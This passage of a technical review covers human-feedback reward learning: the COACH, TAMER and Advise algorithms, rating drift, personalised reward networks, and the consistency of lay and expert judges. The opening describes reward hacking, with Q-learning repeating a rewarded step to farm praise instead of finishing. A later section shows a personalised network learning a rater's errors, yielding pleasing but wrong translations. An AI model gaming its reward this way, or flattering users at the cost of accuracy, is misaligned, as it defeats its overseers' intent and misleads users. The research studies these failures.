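The best-known failure comes from treating praise as an ordinary reward and maximising its total. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in a grid where the learner had to walk around a row of forbidden cells. A simulated trainer gave +1 for every correct step, +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 for anything else.

The safe route takes nine steps, so finishing can earn at most 14. But a learner can also take a correct step, go back, and take it again, collecting +1 every two steps indefinitely. With the discount factor γ set to 0.99, this loop is worth about 50. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell into such loops and avoided finishing. Arumugam and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that should patrol a room. If it gets a reward at each corner and a penalty for crossing the middle,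 it will learn to stand in one corner.

TAMER avoids these loops by considering only the next action, but it handles fading praise poorly. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward.

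The single reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate for staying, so it lowered the estimate. For example, if the estimates were 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a reward of 1 could lower the estimate for staying to 2.5, below the one for moving forward. A trainer who gives smaller rewards because the robot is doing well can therefore undo what the robot has learned. In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action, however small the signal.

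The Advise algorithm would have trouble with a trainer who changes their mind about a middling action. If the trainer approves the action five times early on because it is better than what came before, Advise with C = 0.8 puts the probability that the action is right at 99.9%. It would then take five disapprovals to bring that probability back to 50%.

The grid test compared three algorithms on three kinds of simulated feedback, with 99 runs of each combination.

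| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Praise for each correct step | Praise loops | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over current behaviour | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best on the feedback it was designed for. COACH was the most adaptable of the three, but the test may have been unfair to TAMER because the grid used a simplified version of it. That version added each signal to a running total for the action, whereas the full algorithm learns to predict the signals.

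### Comparisons with human trainers

On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. For one of the more complex behaviours, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward that applied to the whole sequence. TAMER has no way to reward such a long stretch of behaviour. But the trainer was one of the authors and used strategies that suit COACH, so these results show what COACH can do with a skilled trainer.

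The same limitation applies to Deep COACH. Arumugam and colleagues applied the update to a neural network that takes images from the 3D game Minecraft as input. The program stores short windows of behaviour, each ending in a feedback signal, and trains on them again. An extra term in the update keeps the action probabilities close to even, so a few button presses can change what the learner does. Two of the researchers trained it with fewer than a hundred signals per task, in 10 to 15 minutes, and gave less feedback as it improved.

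Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to walk to a gold block, though Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On a task of patrolling the edge of a room, Deep COACH circled fairly steadily, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some runs permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep TAMER also got stuck turning left and right, because signals given close together applied to overlapping stretches of behaviour and so credited opposite turns. These results are only weak evidence for COACH's reading of approval, since there were five runs on one task, three on the other, and no outside trainers. Arumugam and colleagues left a comparison with inexperienced trainers to later work.

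Another approach is to make the approval less ambiguous. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called SEED on a robot arm. The person judges whole skills, such as "pick up the object here". The screen marks the proposed spot on a camera image, and the person answers "good" or "bad" before the arm moves. The arm carries out only approved proposals. As in TAMER, a network learns to predict the verdicts, but SEED doesn't have to model a delay between an action and its verdict, and one verdict covers what would otherwise be about 100 small movements.

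The robot learned to sweep a toy into a dustpan, to put a toy away in a drawer, and to cook a sausage and place it in a bun. A version of TAMER in which the person judged each small movement never completed any of these tasks with the same amount of feedback. One person trained the robot twice on each task, and the second attempts went much better than the first, so the trainers were evidently learning too. Both systems predict approval, so the difference in their results came from what the person was judging. At least on long tasks, what the person judges may well matter more than whether the system predicts approval or treats it as an advantage.

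### When the scale itself moves

People's feedback can also change when the learner's behaviour does not. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, showed 90 Mechanical Turk workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated the clips "good" or "bad", and the other half rated them from 0 to 10. Nobody told them that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

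Of the 45 people who gave numbers, 41 had average ratings that shifted by more than half a point between the first and second halves, rising for 25 and falling for 16. After correction for multiple tests, the change in ratings was significant for 27 of the 45, compared with 15 of the 45 who answered "good" or "bad". A 6 in the second half may therefore not mean what it meant in the first, and an engineer who treats everything above 5 as praise will mistake some negative ratings for positive ones, or the reverse.

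Yu and colleagues' remedy, STEADY, sorts each person's ratings into a "good" pool and a "bad" pool. It splits the first 20 ratings by whether they are above that person's average. It then puts each later rating in whichever pool leaves the two further apart, and moves some ratings between the pools if the pools overlap. STEADY gives the learner a positive or negative sign, with a weight that depends on where the rating lies relative to the two pools.

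The researchers trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real arm, scoring it on a scale from −50 to 14. Learners trained on numerical ratings with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on "good" or "bad", and 5.1 points more than those trained on the numerical ratings with 5 subtracted. People rated recorded clips and never saw a learner respond to their feedback, so the experiment does not test how well STEADY works when people praise a learner less as it improves.

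It is also unclear whether STEADY helped by correcting for drift. One alternative compared each rating with the average of a sliding window of 20 ratings. This follows a moving scale more directly than STEADY's pools, which keep every rating from the session and so adjust slowly. Yet the alternative did worst, 6.1 points behind STEADY. The gain more likely came from fitting the scale to each person and keeping some of the difference between mild and strong approval.

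## Can a reward network adapt to the person giving the feedback?

Yu and colleagues could train a separate learner for each person because each person had rated 200 clips. A chatbot user will rarely give that many judgements, so engineers usually pool everybody's judgements and fit one reward network to them. Pooling is sensible if people's judgements differ only through random error, but if people want different things, the network learns an average of their wishes.

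### What pooling does to opposite tastes

Suppose 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, and each user picks the version they like 90% of the time. The brief version wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.32 higher than the detailed version. The network would learn the same rewards if every user had a slight preference for brevity and picked the brief version 58% of the time. A policy trained on these rewards learns to write briefly for everyone, including the 40% who want detail.

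The average can even favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. For example, two groups of equal size might compare brief, medium and detailed answers. The first group's true rewards are 1 for brief, 0 for medium and −4 for detailed, and the second group's are −4 for brief, 0 for medium and 1 for detailed. Users prefer medium to brief 27% of the time in the first group and 98% of the time in the second, or 63% overall. Overall, they prefer medium to detailed just as often, so the network ranks medium first.

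A medium-length answer may be a tolerable compromise between users who want short answers and users who want long ones, but a point halfway between two destinations usually isn't. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a simulated maze where users wanted an agent to go to different places. A policy trained on a shared reward network went to a wrong goal that satisfied none of them.

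*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to show what is lost by pooling feedback. A player chooses between two answers, and a randomly drawn user then approves or disapproves. Let p be the chance that a given user prefers the first answer. A player who must choose before seeing the user can expect approval at most max(E[p], 1 − E[p]) of the time. A player who sees the user first can expect E[max(p, 1 − p)], which is never lower. In the 60/40 example, these rates are 58% and 90%. If every user leans the same way, the two rates are equal and adapting gains nothing.

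### A latent vector for each user

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method that Poddar and colleagues introduced, is a feedback-conditioned reward network. It summarises each user in a list of numbers, z, called a latent vector because nobody observes it directly. An encoder takes several comparisons by one user, with the choices marked, and returns a mean and a variance for each number in z. The reward network takes a new answer together with a z drawn from that distribution, and returns a score. Engineers train the encoder and the reward network together, on comparisons from many users, to maximise

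E[ log P(choice | answers, z) ] − β × KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term increases as the network gets better at predicting the user's choices. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution q and a standard bell curve p that is the same for everybody. This discourages the encoder from memorising individual users. A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder turns the answers into a vector without retraining. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions gave equally good policies with half as many answers.

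The training data consist of comparisons, which give little information about the scale of the rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors led to rewards of very different sizes, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. To fix this, they replaced each outcome's raw reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that outcome to others.

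"Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning" tests its method, VPL, on language using simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers on several qualities. One type of user always prefers the more helpful of two answers, and the other prefers the more honest. After pairs on which the two types agreed were removed, a version of VPL based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single network shared by all users. With four types of user, VPL predicted 61.5% and the shared network 53.5%. A shared network can hardly beat chance when two equally common types disagree on every pair, so any method that can tell the types apart could easily do better on this test.

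### When the network ignores the vector

These gains largely disappeared when Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran VPL on larger Llama 3 models. With two types of user, the 8-billion-parameter version predicted 62.7% of choices correctly, against 62.6% for a shared network. With four types, it predicted 57.1%, against 57.4%. The shared network's accuracy with two types suggests that this version of the data included pairs on which the types agreed. That would leave less to gain from personalisation, but it doesn't explain why VPL gained almost nothing.

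Kim and Kim trace the failure to posterior collapse, a known problem with this kind of encoder. Early in training, the vector is an unreliable guide to a user's choices. The reward network can improve its predictions from the full prompt and answer alone, so it learns to ignore the vector. Once the vector no longer helps prediction, the encoder can still reduce the penalty by returning the same bell curve for every user. In the four-type data, none of the vector's dimensions varied noticeably between users at any of the three values of β Kim and Kim tried.

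Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), starts from an observation about encoders that work. For each user, they invented an opposite user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. A working encoder gave the opposite user a mean with the reverse sign and about the same variance, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same output. SPL therefore adds a loss that pushes the encoder towards this mirror image:

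½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ is the encoder's mean, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, the primes mark the opposite user, and η balances the two parts of the loss. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. SPL also uses the swapped comparisons to reshape the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, and it lets the vector scale and shift the network's representation of each answer. SPL still needs only comparisons from a new user.

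SPL raised accuracy on the four-type data to 62.2%, and 96% of the vector's dimensions varied between users. On the two-type data, it raised accuracy by only about a point. When Kim and Kim removed the mirror-image loss but kept the other two changes, accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 62.1%, so the result did not depend on that loss. With only two to four comparisons per user, SPL's lead over a shared network on the 3-billion-parameter model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2.

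Preventing collapse does not guarantee useful personalisation. In the two-type data, about 90% of VPL's dimensions varied between users at the middle value of β, but its accuracy was almost the same as a shared network's.

### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues give each user a set of weights on features that all users share:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each feature φ is a number the network computes from the prompt x and the answer y. In the example of brief and detailed answers, one feature might track length, and its weight would be negative for some users and positive for others. The network learns the features and the original raters' weights from ordinary comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, engineers freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is a simple classification problem that needs only a few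 comparisons. The result is a personal reward function that can score any answer.

Their analysis also explains why more data from the same raters is a poor substitute for more raters. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss over the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

√( (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the V_within term. For a fixed budget, this formula favours one comparison from each of as many raters as possible, although one comparison gives little information about that rater's weights.

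In tests with language models, the method's advantage over a shared network grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. The method can fit a new user even if no rater had the same combination of tastes. But if a user cares about something none of the features measure, no choice of weights will capture it.

### Past comparisons in the context

A language model can also read a user's history as text. The prompt contains the user's past comparisons, with the answers labelled "chosen" and "rejected", followed by a new answer for the model to score. Engineers train the whole model in advance on many users' histories, so it needs no further training for a new user, only enough comparisons to show that user's preferences.

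In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward networks that are shown a user's past comparisons use the preferences recorded in them. They gave each simulated user a history of four comparisons and trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They then reversed preference labels in the history without changing the text of the answers. They counted only cases where the network had originally predicted the user's choice between two new answers correctly, and where every simulated user consistent with the altered history would choose the other answer. A network that fully understood the labels should therefore have changed its prediction almost every time, but on average the networks changed 14.05% of their predictions.

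The networks did use the history in training. For the smaller model on the two-type data, including it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%. Accuracy on new examples was only 53%, which suggests that the model had learned shortcuts, perhaps from the topics of a user's earlier questions. An explicit instruction to attend to the labels raised the rate of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on the two-type data but lowered it from 21% to 8% on the four-type data. These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may use the labels better. Still, the result shows that a person's history can raise a network's training accuracy without the network learning what that person prefers.

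Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, identify another obstacle in a simplified one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) that averages a person's past choices and applies a fixed linear map to the result. The average is a curved function of the person's true reward weights, because the chance of choosing an answer levels off as the preference for it grows. No single linear map can undo that curve for every possible person, so some predictions stay biased even after unlimited comparisons.

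Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone cannot be enough to adapt to unseen people, but their proof covers only the simplified network. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a person chooses one answer over another depends on how strongly they prefer it, so an ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights from enough varied comparisons.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. In their model of decision-making, the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in reward, so the relationship is no longer curved. They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, treating a small group of participants as a new type of person. Given 4, 8 and 16 past choices, GPT-2 correctly predicted 58%, 63% and 63% of the new group's choices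 without response times, and 61%, 67% and 71% with them. These are real human choices, but the test shows adaptation to a small group rather than to one individual.

### Weights that change for each user

Wang and colleagues' own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the history into the network's weights. The network reads each past comparison and produces an internal representation of the chosen answer, k⁺, and of the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates a weight matrix W in every sixth layer:

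W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size and v is a direction derived from the part of the network that computes the reward. The update raises the scores of new answers that resemble the user's chosen answers and lowers those of answers that resemble rejected ones. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so "chosen" and "rejected" can't function as interchangeable text. Engineers train the whole network beforehand so that these updates lead to good predictions. The network can then adapt to a new user from four comparisons, without another round of training.

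When Wang and colleagues repeated the reversal test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its predictions. It also had the highest accuracy on all three of their datasets. The third, PersonalLLM, simulates each user as a different mixture of ten existing reward models. The table gives the results for the smaller model. It includes MRM, which, much like reward features, fits each user a combination of shared reward functions.

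| Method | Two types | Four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| History in context | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

SPL did little better than a shared network here, with smaller models than Kim and Kim used. P-TTT's inventors ran this comparison, so it needs independent repetition, as VPL's history shows. It also provides little evidence about adapting to unfamiliar people. The first two datasets use the same types of user in training and testing, so a network only has to recognise which of two or four known types a user belongs to. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users, but Wang and colleagues report one accuracy figure for new and familiar users together.

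### Taste or mistake?

A network that fits one person more closely also fits that person's mistakes. The English-only rater described earlier, for example, prefers the fluent translation with the missing "not". In a shared network, the choices of bilingual raters would count against that preference. A personal network would learn that this rater likes fluent translations, and a policy trained on it could end up producing translations that please the rater but are wrong.

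A few comparisons can't show whether an unusual choice reflects a taste or an error. Suppose 10% of people have an unusual taste and choose accordingly 90% of the time, while everyone else makes the same choice by accident 10% of the time. After one such choice, taste and accident are equally likely. A second such choice raises the odds in favour of taste to 9 to 1, but a new user who supplies only four comparisons, each on a different subject, may not get a second chance to show that taste.

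A user's systematic error can look the same as a preference. One user may like short answers, while another may not notice that they leave out an important condition. If both choose the short answer equally often, no number of comparisons will distinguish them. Response times may not help either, since a person who has missed a problem can choose as quickly as one with a strong preference. An engineer would need other evidence, such as the user's choice after someone points out the omission, or a separate estimate of how reliable the user is.

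None of these five studies reports a test of whether a network can tell taste from systematic error. The closest experiments flip labels at random, which imitates only random error. When Poddar and colleagues flipped 25% of a user's survey answers, VPL still beat a shared network, and longer surveys helped, but at 50% VPL lost its advantage. With 25% of labels flipped in the four-type data, SPL's accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. P-TTT responds to reversed labels, but its update is the same whether a label reflects an opposite taste or a mistake, so it can adapt to errors too.

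The simulated users in the UltraFeedback tests cannot make systematic mistakes, because the researchers count as correct whatever a user's criterion selects. If a user who values helpfulness picks the more helpful but less honest answer, a network gets full credit for predicting that choice. To distinguish preferences from mistakes, researchers would need to have real lay judges compare answers whose faults experts had identified, then count how often personal and shared networks repeated each judge's mistakes.

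## How consistent are lay judges, and should they rate or compare?

A reward network fitted to one person is only useful if that person would give much the same judgements on another day. Researchers test this by showing people the same item twice. They also give the same items to several people, because a network fitted to pooled judgements is only useful if people agree. Both kinds of consistency depend heavily on the task, and partly on whether people rate single outputs or compare two.

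### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two judges give the same answer is a misleading measure of consistency when one answer is very common. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should act on a person's stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. The figure would have been the same if the second annotator had picked the rejected pair at random, so it doesn't show whether the two would have found the same faults.

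Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each answer. In this example, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 99.5%, so kappa is 0.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to rating scales, to any number of judges and to items that some judges skipped. As James explains in *Counting on Consensus* (2026), it starts from disagreement:

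α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

On a rating scale, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two scores. Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point. Two scores picked at random differ by about 1.4 points (the square root of the average squared difference). At an alpha of 0.23, two people's scores for the same item differ by about 1.2 points, and at 0.8 by about 0.6. When people choose between two equally popular answers, random choices match half the time, and an alpha of 0.24 means two people's choices match about 62% of the time.

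Researchers often attach words such as "fair" or "substantial" to ranges of alpha, but James points out that they do not all accept the same cut-offs. A low alpha also matters less when an engineer averages many judges. If their errors are independent, the average of k judges has a reliability of about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.28, the average of 16 people's scores has a reliability of 0.86.

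### Rating and comparing the same translations

For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same translations. They chose 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The translations in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen people compared the two translations in each pair, with "no preference" as a third option. A quarter of the items appeared twice. The judges were university students fluent in both languages, so they could check each translation against the German.

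| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.23, or 0.28 when standardised | 0.24 |
| Agreement of people with themselves (average alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Average ease of the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Strength of the reward network's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU score of the translation system after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

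People agreed with one another only weakly in both formats. They repeated their own comparisons more reliably than their own ratings, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by that person's spread, significantly changed agreement between people. This removes the effect of some people being harsher than others, and comparisons have no equivalent correction.

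Kreutzer and colleagues also raised agreement by leaving out some of the data. The eight most self-consistent raters reached an alpha of 0.51 with one another, and the five most self-consistent people in the comparison group reached 0.39. When the most disputed items were dropped, with at least 70% of all items kept, alpha was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32). Unreliability therefore came more from particular people in the ratings and more from particular items in the comparisons, such as two translations with similar errors. Raters also disagreed about translations that left something out, even though they could all read the original.

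The researchers then trained one reward network to predict the average standardised rating and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. They tested both on 1,314 new translations, measuring quality by how few edits would turn each translation into a reference translation. Both networks' predictions correlated only weakly with quality, but the correlation was stronger for the network trained on ratings.

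The comparison network did no better when a program supplied the comparisons, so inconsistent judges cannot be the main reason for the gap. A more likely reason is that people only compared two translations of the same sentence. The check involved ranking all the translations together, but people's answers contained no direct information about whether a translation of one sentence was better than a translation of another.

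Finally, each network supplied the rewards for training a translation system. The system was scored on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating network raised the score by 1.1 points and the comparison network by 0.8. The score rose by 5.5 points when a program instead scored every attempt against a reference, giving the system unlimited clean rewards.

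Another run suggests that the small number of judged translations caused much of that gap, and that the raters' inconsistency had almost no effect once their ratings were averaged. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward network on scores that a program had computed for the same 800 translations, and the system reached 28.2, only 0.1 more than with human ratings. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters made no significant difference either. These results are much less informative about a product where each output gets one rating from one user. An earlier attempt to train a translation system on shoppers' star ratings had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

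### When each format should win

The usual advice is to ask for comparisons rather than ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as generally easier to give, with less bias and inconsistency. One reason it gives is that a rating depends on an unstated baseline, as in the virtual-dog experiment. When comparing, judges can see the alternative they are judging against.

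Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because they found them easier for people to give consistently, particularly on the robot tasks. But they noticed this in the course of the work and did not measure agreement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticises "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons and notes that the studies recommending them had not evaluated how reliable the judgements were.

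The robot and translation results are compatible because raters have a fixed standard for translations but not for robot clips. A rater who can read the German sentence knows roughly what a perfect translation requires. With a two-second clip of a half-trained robot, whether a lurch forward deserves two points or four depends on the other clips, which change as the robot learns. A judge who only compares two clips doesn't have to decide how many points each deserves.

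A comparison doesn't show whether either output is acceptable. Someone who prefers the better of two wrong translations gives the same answer as someone who prefers the better of two good ones. A comparison also needs two outputs for the same request, while users of a product usually see one. Ratings avoid both problems, but only if people use the scale consistently. Standardising a person's ratings takes a fair number of them, and Yu and colleagues found that a person's scale can drift during a session.

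*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons to find the best few items in a large set. Thumbs up or down ratings can be cheaper to collect and quickly separate good items from bad ones. Once several items all have approval, comparisons are better at putting them in order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, those three answers, if correct, give the whole order without anyone comparing the other pairs. Starting with ratings and then moving to comparisons would also make sense when training a policy. Early outputs range from useless to passable, and a rating can tell them apart. Later outputs may be so similar that most of them get the same rating, though people also find similar outputs the hardest to compare.

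The two formats can produce conflicting results. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored chatbot replies both individually and in pairs. On 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores were inconsistent 58% of the time. Coin flips would conflict only half the time, so this figure probably includes many pairs that tied in one set but not the other. The study suggests that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two replies together. If so, switching formats may change what the reward network learns as well as how much error it contains.

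### Agreement about chatbot replies

Recent measurements of how well people agree about language models' replies vary too widely for one figure to describe them all. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 replies, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, where 1 is perfect. But in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose between replies from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

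*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people agree with themselves. Ten people compared pairs of replies that used stored information about a user, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 58.6% (17 of 29) when the original preference had been slight and 74% for the rest. The researchers therefore used only strong preferences to test their models.

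If a person picks one reply 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A self-agreement of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the answers were wrong. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this sort of variation on close pairs, and a network can learn from it because the person still picks one reply more often than the other.

### Preferences that form during the question

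That calculation assumes that the person has a steady leaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in a 2026 conference paper, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that people often don't. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Experiments also found that people would choose A over B but give B the higher score, or change their answer when the question described the same facts differently.

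Ghafouri and colleagues divide recorded preferences into four types, each of which calls for a different response:

- a non-attitude, with no preference behind it, which engineers should discard or give less weight
- a constructed preference, which the person puts together on the spot and which may change with the wording or the moment, so that engineers need to ask more carefully
- a measurement artefact, such as a score from someone who didn't read the reply, which calls for a better task or better screening
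- a genuine preference, which engineers can use for training

Ghafouri and colleagues' first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They acknowledge that these counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. The scores also came from conversations, so the same greeting may have had different text around it each time. The paper gives both 20% and 55% for how often PRISM's raters were inconsistent on near-identical prompts at the same similarity threshold, so the actual rate is unclear.

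The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's scores for how harmful various requests are. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the score differences were above 30 points. When the requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but these differences largely cancelled out, giving averages of 48 and 49. When they asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people scored the versions that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Averaging more scores would remove the variation in the first case but leave the 15-point difference in the second. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a reasonable person might find "ignoring alarms" more worrying than the wording in the other version.

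The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. But the paper counts raters as inconsistent if their scores for different requests on the same theme varied a lot compared with random selections of their own scores. By this measure, someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones would count as inconsistent, while someone who condemns everything on a theme would count as consistent. Some verdicts would also presumably change with any new panel. In the appendix's simulated panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

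Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of errors would not be enough, because no such model can recover a preference from someone who has none. They doubt that carelessness explains all the inconsistency, because some remains among people who pass attention checks. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measures produces better reward models. Their evidence is a good reason to check whether preferences are stable, particularly on questions of value, but it does not show how much existing training data reflects unstable preferences.

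Wu tested how firmly people hold to their choices. Participants chose between two replies and then had to explain their choice, but four times each, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" through the planet Venus. Shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The swaps show that a written justification is a poor check on whether someone had a good reason for a choice, but not that the original choices were arbitrary, since those were made before the swaps.

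Repeating some items is a better check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement task would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

A judge can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. James distinguishes reliability (how consistently people apply a standard) from validity (whether they are measuring the right thing), and high agreement is evidence only of reliability.

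Suppose three people who read only English judge 100 translations from German. Fifty are fluent and 50 are clumsy, and half of each group get the meaning wrong. If all three people approve the fluent translations and reject the clumsy ones, their alpha is a perfect 1, and they would give the same answers again next week. But they are right about the meaning only half the time. A fourth judge, who reads German and approves exactly the faithful translations, agrees with each of the others on 50 of the 100, which is no better than chance. Removing the fourth judge would raise the panel's agreement but leave nobody who can check the meaning.

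Removing disputed items carries a similar risk, since one judge may have noticed an error that the others missed. James warns that even experts can agree closely while amplifying a bias they share, and that tight deadlines may raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. In *TaP*, language models used as judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators, but models with similar training may also make similar mistakes.

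## What do lay judges miss that experts catch?

Having experts judge the same outputs as lay judges is a direct way to find out what lay judges miss, but few public datasets allow this. In PRISM, for example, each conversation has only one judge. MultiPref is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers, which came from six language models. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the data, reports 227 workers and 5,323 prompts.

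### Two panels, the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' label (first answer, second answer or tie) differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, and the two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons.

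Two panels can contradict each other by chance, so the 9.2% isn't necessarily the share of cases in which crowdworkers missed something. If every judge, expert or not, has an 80% chance of preferring the better answer, two pairs of judges who each agree within their pair will still name opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha doesn't report how often two panels of the same kind contradict each other, and this can't be calculated directly from MultiPref, which has only two judges of each kind per item.

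The experts are not a reliable standard either, since two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Judgments from three language models matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which is one sign that the panels differ. That gap could reflect different tastes or just noisier labels from the experts.

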